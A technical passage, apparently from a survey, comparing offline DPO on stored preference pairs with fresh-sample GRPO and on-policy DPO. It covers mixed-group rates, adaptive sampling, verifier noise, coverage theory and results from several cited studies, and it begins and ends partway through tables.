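| Pass rate $p$ | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
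| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time is as likely to yield no pair as one it gets right 10 per cent of the time.

Putting a dataset's average pass rate into the formula overestimates the share of mixed groups, because prompts vary widely in difficulty. Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, sampled eight responses to each of 1,500 mathematics problems, and on average 40.3 per cent were right. If every problem had that pass rate, 98 per cent of the groups would be mixed. The actual share was 47.2 per cent, because the responses to many problems were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

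A low pass rate can come from the prompt template rather than from hard problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a base model of about one billion parameters on school mathematics. With one template, 62.6 per cent of responses had the required answer tags but only 0.08 per cent were correct. At that rate, 99.4 per cent of groups of eight would contain only wrong responses, and a run of 6,400 groups would contain about 40 mixed ones. Another template raised the success rate to 18.3 per cent and the expected share of mixed groups to 80 per cent. Both estimates apply the average success rate to every problem, so the real shares of mixed groups are probably lower.

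### Pairs from continuous scores

Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so a group of responses scored this way almost always yields a pair. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built pairs from 16 scored responses and dropped a prompt only if all 16 scores were identical. Ties are more common when a judge gives whole-number scores. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring four responses per prompt for safety from 1 to 5, and a model that reliably answers safely could easily get the same score on all four.

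The pair may not mean much, though. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, a reward model still ranks them, and DPO then makes one of the wrong answers more probable. This could help if the chosen answer contains better reasoning, but it could also just reward a confident tone. If all eight are right, the model can only learn things like style or length from the pair. The group's average score helps somewhat in identifying these cases. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to measure how difficult a prompt is for the model, much as one would use a pass rate.

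Wan and colleagues combine the reward model's score with a check of the final answer. They double a positive score if the answer is right and halve it if the answer is wrong, and do the reverse with negative scores. This doesn't always rank right answers above wrong ones, since a right answer with a score of 0.5 ends up at 1, below a wrong answer whose score is halved from 3 to 1.5.

### Resampling and adaptive sampling

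The simplest remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample more prompts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of GRPO for long reasoning, uses this method under the name dynamic sampling. It draws 16 responses per prompt and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed groups. Unanimous groups add nothing to the gradient, so removing them changes only how many useful prompts each update contains. This matters more as training goes on, because Yu and colleagues saw the share of groups with only correct responses rise steadily.

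Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest gain from any one change, though it might have been different if they had added dynamic sampling earlier. Dynamic sampling needs more responses per update, but they report that the model reached the same accuracy in less time. When a system waits for the slowest response before it updates, generating additional short responses adds little delay.

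In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that DAPO usually discards the prompts the model most needs to learn. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 responses has only a 15 per cent chance of passing its filter. They argue that many of these prompts are solvable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5 per cent of their problems with one attempt and 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 attempts.

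Their method keeps sampling the same prompt until it has enough right and wrong responses or reaches a limit, which was 32 in their tests. It then trains on four of the responses and calculates their advantages from the pass rate in the whole pool. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 responses | 45.3 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 46.1 |
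| GRPO, 16 responses | 47.3 |
| DAPO | 45.9 |
| Sampling until balanced | 47.6 |

Xiong and colleagues estimate that their method requires sampling about 8 to 10 responses per prompt, so the closest comparison is GRPO with 8 responses, which it beats by 1.5 points. Each update took 2.8 times as long as with four-response GRPO, or 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model. They had also removed every problem that the starting model failed all 16 times, so the test provides little evidence about the hardest prompts.

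The same approach works for collecting DPO pairs. A developer who stops as soon as a prompt has one right and one wrong response needs on average

$$\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}-1$$

responses. That is 3 at $p=0.5$, about 10 at $p=0.1$ and 100 at $p=0.01$. Adaptive sampling avoids waste on prompts of middling difficulty, but any method that waits for the model to find a right answer has to pay roughly $1/p$.

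BEACON, Wan and colleagues' method, is designed for continuous scores and often stops sampling early on difficult prompts. It starts with three responses, estimates the mean and spread of the scores, and draws another response only if the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed penalty for sampling. When the scores hardly vary, it stops early, even if all the responses are poor. Wan and colleagues compared it with always drawing 16 responses, over seven rounds of DPO on MATH problems. They report similar accuracy from fewer samples, but only in a graph of one experiment. The stopping rule also ignores the rejected response, since it depends only on improving the best score.

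Some methods try to learn from all-wrong groups without finding a right answer. RL-ZVP gives tokens non-zero advantages based on how uncertain the model was when it generated them. LENS penalises wrong answers more when the model was confident. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested both on models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and found results close to its GRPO baseline. Adding a stronger model's solutions to the loss helped on image tasks but lowered scores on text and video.

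### A short GRPO run before DPO

Verma and Ravindran try to improve the stored pairs by training the model that generates them. Their method, G2D, has three stages:

1. They run GRPO for $K$ updates from an instruction-tuned model, with two responses per prompt and a limit of 384 tokens.

2. They freeze the resulting model and sample eight responses per prompt at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. A verifier scores the responses, and each mixed group supplies one random right/wrong pair. This stage allows 512 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 896 for Llama-3.1-8B.

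3. They discard the GRPO-trained weights and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the pairs with DPO, for three passes over the data.

With $K=0$ this is ordinary offline DPO on self-generated pairs. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 (a set of 500 test problems), averaged over five random seeds, and approximate hours on one A100 GPU.

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen hours | Llama accuracy | Llama hours |
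|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| DPO, $K=0$ | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| G2D, $K=150$ | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| G2D, $K=300$ | 59.2 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
| G2D, $K=500$ | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| G2D, $K=700$ | 56.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| G2D, $K=1000$ | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

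With 150 warm-up updates, Qwen scored 6.2 points higher than with plain DPO. Llama gained at most 2.3 points, at $K=500$, and did slightly worse than plain DPO at $K=150$. Accuracy on GSM8K, which G2D did not train on, stayed within about a point and a half for each model.

The hours are hard to reconcile because G2D with $K=1000$ includes 1,000 GRPO updates, then sampling and DPO, yet it supposedly took 6 hours less than 1,000 GRPO updates alone. The short running time for $K=150$ is plausible, but its exact ratio to GRPO's is uncertain.

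### Temperature and problem difficulty

Sampling settings affected the number of usable prompts much more than the warm-up did. Verma and Ravindran report that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the share of mixed groups from 23.3 to 47.2 per cent. But the figures for 0.8 add up to only 86.6 per cent. If the missing groups were all mixed, the share at 0.8 would be 36.7 per cent and the gain about 10 points. A higher temperature might also produce more pairs but worse responses, and Verma and Ravindran don't report how DPO performs on pairs from the lower temperature.

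They also recommend choosing problems that the starting model solves 30 to 60 per cent of the time. MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and replacing level 5 with level 2 reportedly raised the share of mixed groups from 26 to 47 per cent. But the results for single levels don't support such a large effect:

| Level | Average pass rate | Mixed | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
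| 3 | 61.5% | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| 5 | 20.9% | 24% | 66% | 10% |

Level 5 has nearly as many mixed groups as level 3. If the level 3 and 4 problems stayed the same, about 73 per cent of the level 2 groups would have to be mixed to reach the new total, although easier problems should produce more groups in which every response is correct. The new set is also easier than the old one but has the same average pass rate, 40.3 per cent. The temperature most likely changed as well. Both comparisons end at 47 per cent, so they may partly measure the same gain.

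### Whether informativeness explains the gain

Verma and Ravindran attribute G2D's results to more informative groups. In their account, a moderate warm-up makes the model uncertain about more problems, while a long one makes it overconfident. Using only mixed groups, they measure this by the average entropy of the pass rate, which is highest when half of a group's responses are right, and by the share of groups with three, four or five right responses out of eight. Both measures peak at $K=150$, where Qwen's accuracy is highest.

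The evidence for this is weak. The reported correlations with accuracy are 0.25 for entropy and 0.37 for the share of middle groups, based on six values of $K$. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives different values, 0.40 and 0.49, but these are still far too low. Without $K=150$, both correlations turn negative, at about −0.63 and −0.75, partly because $K=700$ has the second-highest value on both measures and nearly the lowest accuracy.

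The measures also barely change. Entropy ranges from 0.751 to 0.770. Going from $K=0$ to $K=150$ adds about 11 groups in the middle range, out of roughly 700, which seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 6 points. The DPO loss does not favour those groups either, since it gives every pair the same weight at the first update.

Small differences in the number of pairs don't explain the gain either. The sets ranged from 680 to 708 pairs, and cutting the $K=0$ set to 680 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. This doesn't show how 300 or 3,000 pairs would perform.

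Every DPO run starts from the same weights, so the better result at $K=150$ must come from the pairs rather than a head start. Results varied by less than a point across seeds, but if the seeds shared a single warm-up run, that spread leaves out differences between warm-ups. The $K=150$ pairs worked better than the starting model's own pairs, even though they came from a slightly different model than the one DPO trained. The chosen responses may have had clearer reasoning, or more of them may have finished in the right format. One way to test this would be to train separately on the $K=0$ and $K=150$ responses, using only problems with mixed groups at both.

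The comparison with GRPO is much weaker evidence, because few prompts could have contributed with groups of two. In a mixed group of eight, at most 57 per cent of the possible pairs contain a right and a wrong response. At the start of training, at most 21 per cent of groups of two would therefore have been mixed, even if all the missing groups at temperature 0.8 were mixed. Each update covered at most 16 prompts, which gives about three useful groups at best. By contrast, Wu and colleagues used 256 problems per batch in their test of groups of two.

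Verma and Ravindran estimate that the 384-token limit cut off about half of the Llama responses that lacked a boxed answer, and they name the limit as a likely reason for GRPO's poor result. In the DAPO experiments, leaving cut-off responses out of the loss raised accuracy from 30 to 36 per cent. G2D therefore beat a constrained GRPO run, and we need better-tuned comparisons to tell whether DPO or GRPO is stronger.

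### Format errors as label noise

A group can also be mixed only because the verifier rejected responses with correct reasoning. About 30 per cent of Llama's responses at $K=0$ had no final answer that the verifier could read, and some of these contained correct reasoning. Verma and Ravindran think this is why Llama needed a longer warm-up, since GRPO also teaches the expected format.

To see the effect on pairs, suppose a verifier rejects 30 per cent of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. If the model always solves a problem, the group should yield no pair, but a group of eight will look mixed 94 per cent of the time. Every rejected response in those pairs is actually right. More generally, the share of rejected responses that are right is

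$$\frac{0.3\,p}{0.3\,p+(1-p)}$$

which is 3 per cent at $p=0.1$, 23 per cent at $p=0.5$ and 73 per cent at $p=0.9$. Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard prompts. If the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers and the model's true pass rate is also 1 per cent, about half of the chosen responses are wrong, however long the developer keeps sampling.

For GRPO, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that random errors multiply the average signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so 70 per cent of the signal remains in the 30 per cent example. Format errors aren't random, though. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) models a verifier that rejects correct answers written with a common piece of LaTeX notation. Training against such a verifier would teach the model to avoid the notation, and more data wouldn't average that out. Avoiding it is harmless if the application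 needs the accepted format anyway, but the developer shouldn't mistake the higher score for better reasoning.

Many of these errors can be fixed. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easy to check. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes verifier errors as often fixable and wrong reference answers as the more persistent problem.

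### Pairs that are too difficult

A pair from a difficult prompt may not help the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that removing the most difficult pairs improved DPO. They trained models on one half of a preference dataset and measured the DPO loss of each pair in the other half. Difficult pairs were those with a high loss, which meant that a model trained on similar data still ranked the two responses wrongly or barely separated them. In tests with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of pairs beat training on all of them. On the larger dataset, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent on average.

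Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. As support, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. They also reversed the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent of pairs. This didn't help, which they took as evidence against labelling errors. But reversing all those labels would help only if more than half were wrong. If a third were wrong, the reversal would create more errors than it removed.

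This finding conflicts with Qi and colleagues' advice to keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins because those have the highest DPO loss. The two studies measured margins with different models, and which approach works may also depend on label quality.

Difficulty here refers to the pair, not the prompt's pass rate. A hard mathematics problem can give an easy pair if the wrong response is obviously broken, and two good responses to an easy prompt can form a difficult pair if they differ only slightly. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) favours hard prompts for GRPO, but it ranks them by pass rate, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues.

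## Why fixed pairs can fall behind fresh samples

The DPO loss on a stored pair depends only on how the policy's probabilities for those two responses have changed. Any other response to the prompt can gain probability without changing that loss. Fresh samples from the policy can show which responses have become more likely, but offline training doesn't draw any.

### A response missing from the pairs

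Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the problem with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained policy gives these two responses the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

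$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. A policy that produces $y_1$ with probability 0.1 and $y_3$ with probability 0.9 therefore minimises the loss just as well as one that always produces $y_1$.

Real language models don't give any response a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. With $\beta=1$, four possible policies compare as follows:

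| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 | 3.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.010 | 3.88 |

A and B have the same loss because both make $y_1$ ten times as probable as $y_2$. C has the lowest loss, although it produces $y_3$ nearly 90 per cent of the time. Adding an explicit KL penalty of 0.1 times the divergence changes the order, with totals of 0.13 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.40 for C. But the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so for text a developer has to estimate it from fresh samples rather than from the stored pair, which doesn't contain $y_3$.

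With fresh sampling, a group of eight responses initially has an 8 per cent chance of containing $y_3$. If training raises the probability of $y_3$ in each sample to 10 per cent, the group's chance of containing it rises to 57 per cent. If the scorer rates $y_3$ poorly, the resulting pairs then push its probability back down. If the scorer wrongly rates $y_3$ highly, fresh sampling raises its probability further, and only the KL penalty limits the increase.

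The example shows which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them training will find. If each response had its own parameter, training from the reference model would raise the parameter for $y_1$, lower the one for $y_2$ by the same amount and leave the one for $y_3$ unchanged. The probability of $y_3$ would then fall.

In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on $y_1$ and $y_2$ can also change the probability of $y_3$. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a small model in which $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and start with equal probabilities. Suppose the only pair prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and a shift of one unit changes the probabilities from a third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the pair become less probable,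 while $y_3$ gains because it shares the second feature with $y_2$. This helps if $y_3$ is the best response, the case Song and colleagues consider, but does harm if $y_3$ is bad.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained models, using a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the pairs, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

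They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for helpfulness and safety. After DPO on the dataset's own pairs, the model gave safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8 per cent. Using pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model and labelled by a reward model raised it to 86.7 per cent, and a second round with new samples raised it to 99.7 per cent, about the same as PPO. The labels also came from a different source, so freshness may not explain the whole gain. Helpfulness did not improve. On a scale where a published model scores zero, it was −2.96 after four rounds, compared with +4.47 for PPO from the same fine-tuned model.

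### Coverage

Reinforcement learning theory describes the missing-response problem with coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy would give. Song and colleagues compare two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

A policy can put all its probability on one response, so the smallest constant that works is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. That is 100 in the three-response example. For text, it is at least $10^{40}$ if the reference policy can produce a 20-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.01, since that response has a reference probability of $10^{-40}$.

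Local coverage requires the bound to hold only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. In the example, a policy within 0.5 of the reference model can give $y_3$ a probability of at most about 0.22, so the constant falls from 100 to about 22.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any performance guarantee, while online methods need only local coverage. The online methods they consider train a reward model on the stored pairs, then optimise the shared objective with samples from the current policy. DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The bound for online methods has the local constant in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$.

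Their proof that DPO can fail is stricter than Xu and colleagues' example, because it holds even when DPO's implied reward is almost right on every response in the data. Suppose the reference model never produces $y_3$, and the best policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the implied rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by 0.05 and $\beta=1$, the learned policy multiplies each of these probabilities by $e^{-0.05}$. They then add up to 0.951, so the remaining 4.9 per cent can go to $y_3$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error leaves 39 per cent. In both cases, giving that probability to $y_3$ makes the divergence from the reference model infinite.

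Online training avoids this because the objective includes the KL divergence itself. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage within that distance is enough.

The allowed divergence may be so large that the weaker condition is hardly weaker. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is 20, but in the version of the example with a reference probability of 0.01, no policy can have a divergence above 4.6. The limit then excludes no policy, so the two conditions are the same. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially with the allowed divergence, so they have to assume it is reasonably small.

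They also tested the KL part of the explanation separately with a method called HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with DPO and adds a KL penalty estimated from unscored responses by the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent. Fresh samples therefore help even without new scores. HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole gap.

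### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues study how it changes when the model being trained also generates the data. They use a simplified policy, called a linear softmax policy, that adjusts the starting model $\pi_0$ according to a list of features $\phi$ of each response:

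$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

Training has to find the weights $\theta^*$ of the target policy. Here, the coverage constant $C$ is the largest possible ratio of the features' variation among the target's responses to their variation among the sampling model's responses. It is large when the starting model rarely produces the responses needed to estimate a weight.

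In this setting, on-policy DPO gets better data as it trains. The first batch is hard to learn from, but if it is large enough, it brings the weights closer to the target. The updated model then produces more informative responses, so a second batch of the same size reduces the error again. If each round halves the error, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. An offline learner has to get all its precision from the starting model's responses.

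Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining error in the weights and $R$ the maximum initial error. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\le\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For the hardest targets, the offline figure is a lower bound for every method that has only pairs sampled from the starting model. In their introduction, Kim and colleagues simplify the comparison to $C/\varepsilon^2$ for offline training and $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for on-policy training. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are $10{,}000\,C$ and $4.6\,C$, which differ by a factor of about 2,200.

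The full bound is less dramatic because of the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on coverage. With $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$:

| Coverage constant $C$ | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 6.9 million | about 1,450 |

On-policy training therefore has a large advantage only when $C$ is much larger than $R^2$, that is, when the starting model covers the target badly. The omitted constants are also large. The formula for the required batch size includes a factor of about 2,800 when $\beta=1/R$ and further factors that grow with the number of features. The result describes how the requirements grow, but it can't predict how many pairs a language model needs.

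The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- Some setting of the weights reproduces the target policy exactly, and each round finds the best weights for its batch.

- Every batch is large enough, roughly $C$ pairs or more before constants. Below that size, the proof doesn't guarantee that coverage improves.

- The preference labels come from the true preference probabilities. With a faulty scorer, the policy converges to the scorer's preferences instead.

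The last assumption, that the on-policy learner receives new, correct information with every batch, matters most for scored response groups. If a learner trained a reward model on the stored pairs and used it to score fresh samples, the offline bound would still apply, because all its preference information would come from those pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore explain an advantage of fresh samples that come with new feedback, while Song and colleagues explain how fresh samples can help without it. Scoring by a verifier or an independent judge fits Kim and colleagues' explanation better.

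Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with actual language models. In the on-policy run on summarisation, a Pythia model of about a billion parameters generated two responses per prompt in each of five rounds, and a larger reward model labelled them. The offline run trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. The on-policy model's win rate and reward score rose quickly, while the offline model's levelled off early and fell after the first epoch. Since both runs started with the same self-generated pairs, the difference came from the later rounds.

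The second experiment used general instructions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 before training. Three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 per cent. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8 per cent after one round, 43.2 per cent after two and 45.4 per cent after three. Offline training achieved about 69 per cent of the gain from three on-policy rounds. These results agree with the direction the theory predicts, but they don't test its predicted rates, which would require measuring how the error falls as the number of pairs grows.

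### The same loss on stored and fresh pairs

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that labels the fresh responses may reflect information that the stored pairs don't contain. Tang and colleagues removed that advantage in their study of the performance gap. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to relabel a preference dataset. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs with the IPO loss. They trained the online policy with the same loss on its own fresh responses, which were labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same relabelled pairs. They then used the golden model to evaluate the results.

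Longer training moves a policy further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared the win rates of online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from that point. They used four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In every case, the win rate rose with the divergence and then fell as the policy fitted its imperfect training signal too closely. The online policy generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so tuning probably didn't cause the gap.

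They tested five possible explanations:

- **Coverage.** An online run sees more varied responses. Tang and colleagues saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This helped little, except on Chat Arena, where it removed much of the gap. Without shuffling, the replay repeats the online run almost exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The timing of the responses therefore matters as well as their content.

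- **Data quality.** They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model.

- **Classification accuracy.** A policy can act as a classifier by ranking two responses according to their log-ratios. The separate preference model was more accurate at this than a policy of the same size, which supports half of the explanation. But policies that classified better did not generate better responses.

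- **The contrastive loss.** They replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. The gap remained on the other tasks they tested but largely disappeared on Chat Arena.

- **Policy size.** They trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly but remained.

The classification results show why a low preference loss can be misleading. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ranked slightly below 50 per cent of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for the offline policies. Ranking depends on the relative probability of two given responses, even if the policy would almost never produce either. In the three-response example, policy C ranks its one pair correctly but still produces $y_3$ 90 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the probability of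 the dataset's winning responses also fell, most of all in the offline runs.

Strong responses can be far from what the starting model writes, which may explain why the data-quality result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses help. Changing the odds between two responses that a model would almost never produce need not improve the ones it does produce. Tang and colleagues found support for this when they varied the source of the pairs again. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. Both kinds of pairs offered a contrast in quality, but being close to the starting model seemed to matter most.

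### Does this contradict the coverage theory?

The shuffled-data result conflicts with a simple reading of the theory. The shuffled dataset contains responses from every stage of the online run, including late ones that should cover a good policy well. If a tenth of the pairs came from a policy with a coverage constant of 2, the whole dataset would have a constant of at most 20 under Kim and colleagues' definition. Given enough pairs and correct labels, an offline learner should therefore do well whatever order the pairs come in, because shuffling a dataset doesn't change the minimum of its loss.

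Tang and colleagues trained a neural network for a limited number of gradient steps, not to that minimum. During such training, a response can be useful at one point and useless at another. Their labels also came from an imperfect preference model. The result is therefore consistent with the theorems, and it shows that differences in optimisation, which the theorems leave out, can produce a large part of the gap.

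Other results from the same study fit the theory better. Under the usual assumptions, offline IPO should produce a policy at least slightly better than the one that generated its data, but the policy trained on pairs from the final online policy fell far short of this. Tang and colleagues suggest that the coverage assumption failed, meaning that some possible responses had no chance of appearing in the data. With ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. It also came closer to the online result on two of three tasks as the policy grew. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for larger models, although Tang and colleagues tested none above 11 billion parameters.

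### Judging can be easier than generating

Tang and colleagues' result is also puzzling because their online policy learned from the same preferences as the offline one. The fresh labels came from a model trained on the stored pairs, so they can't add any information about human preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs lead to the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact.

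They then tested for the gap in practice by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same pairs as the DPO policy. The starting model generated 25 responses per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and they ran DPO on the best and worst responses for each prompt. This beat DPO on the original human-labelled pairs with the same number of updates and hyperparameters.

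Swamy and colleagues call the new procedure online DPO, but in the terms used here, its first round is offline training on self-generated pairs. It also selects the extremes of 25 responses, so better chosen responses could explain part of the gain. A later experiment partly separates these effects. When the original pairs also came from the starting model, the first round did no better than ordinary DPO, but a further round with samples from the DPO-trained policy improved the result. That improvement can't come from removing a mismatch at the start of training, so it is evidence that refreshing the samples helps.

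Two checks by Swamy and colleagues are relevant to the earlier explanations. Adding prompts to nearly triple the number of fresh pairs hardly changed the win rate, which suggests that easier optimisation isn't the only reason fresh pairs help. The offline and online runs also used the same kind of regularisation, yet the gap between them remained. They agree with Song and colleagues that poor control of the KL divergence contributes to the problem, but they don't think it is the whole cause.

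Their own explanation is that judging good responses can be simpler to learn than writing them. In their example of a maze, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to choose the right turn at every junction. A limited set of preferences may be enough to learn the first skill but not the second. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, on-policy training searches for a policy that does well under that rule, while offline DPO has to find a good policy directly from the pairs, among many more candidates.

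In support, Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted unseen preferences better than policies trained as classifiers, even when both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. This is indirect evidence that judging summaries is simple. It comes from one task and small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

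A verifier strengthens the case for fresh samples. It scores responses using the correct answer rather than a learned rule, so its label for a new response can add information that no stored pair contains. The argument that sampling adds nothing new applies only when the scorer was trained only on the stored pairs.

Fresh samples should also matter more when the best responses are missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues attribute this condition to Tajwar and colleagues, who argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that on-policy methods have an advantage when the reward model's highest scores lie outside the range of the stored responses. According to Tang and colleagues, the study found no clear gain when the highest scores lay within that range. In the three-response example, a stored pair is enough to favour $y_1$ if $y_1$ is best,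 but if $y_3$ is best, the model has to produce it before it can be scored.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is conclusive, because a reward model's scores are least reliable on responses unlike its training data. A high score on such a response can reflect a real improvement or an error that the policy learns to exploit. Rescoring those responses independently would show which it is.

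## Measured results of offline, semi-online and on-policy training

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh samples most directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss at several refresh intervals $s$, and with GRPO at $s=1$, on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a verifier checked answers to problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. For general instructions, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

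### One model at several refresh intervals

The mathematics figures are accuracies averaged over 50 responses per problem. The NuminaMath column covers 1,980 problems held out of training. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
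| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
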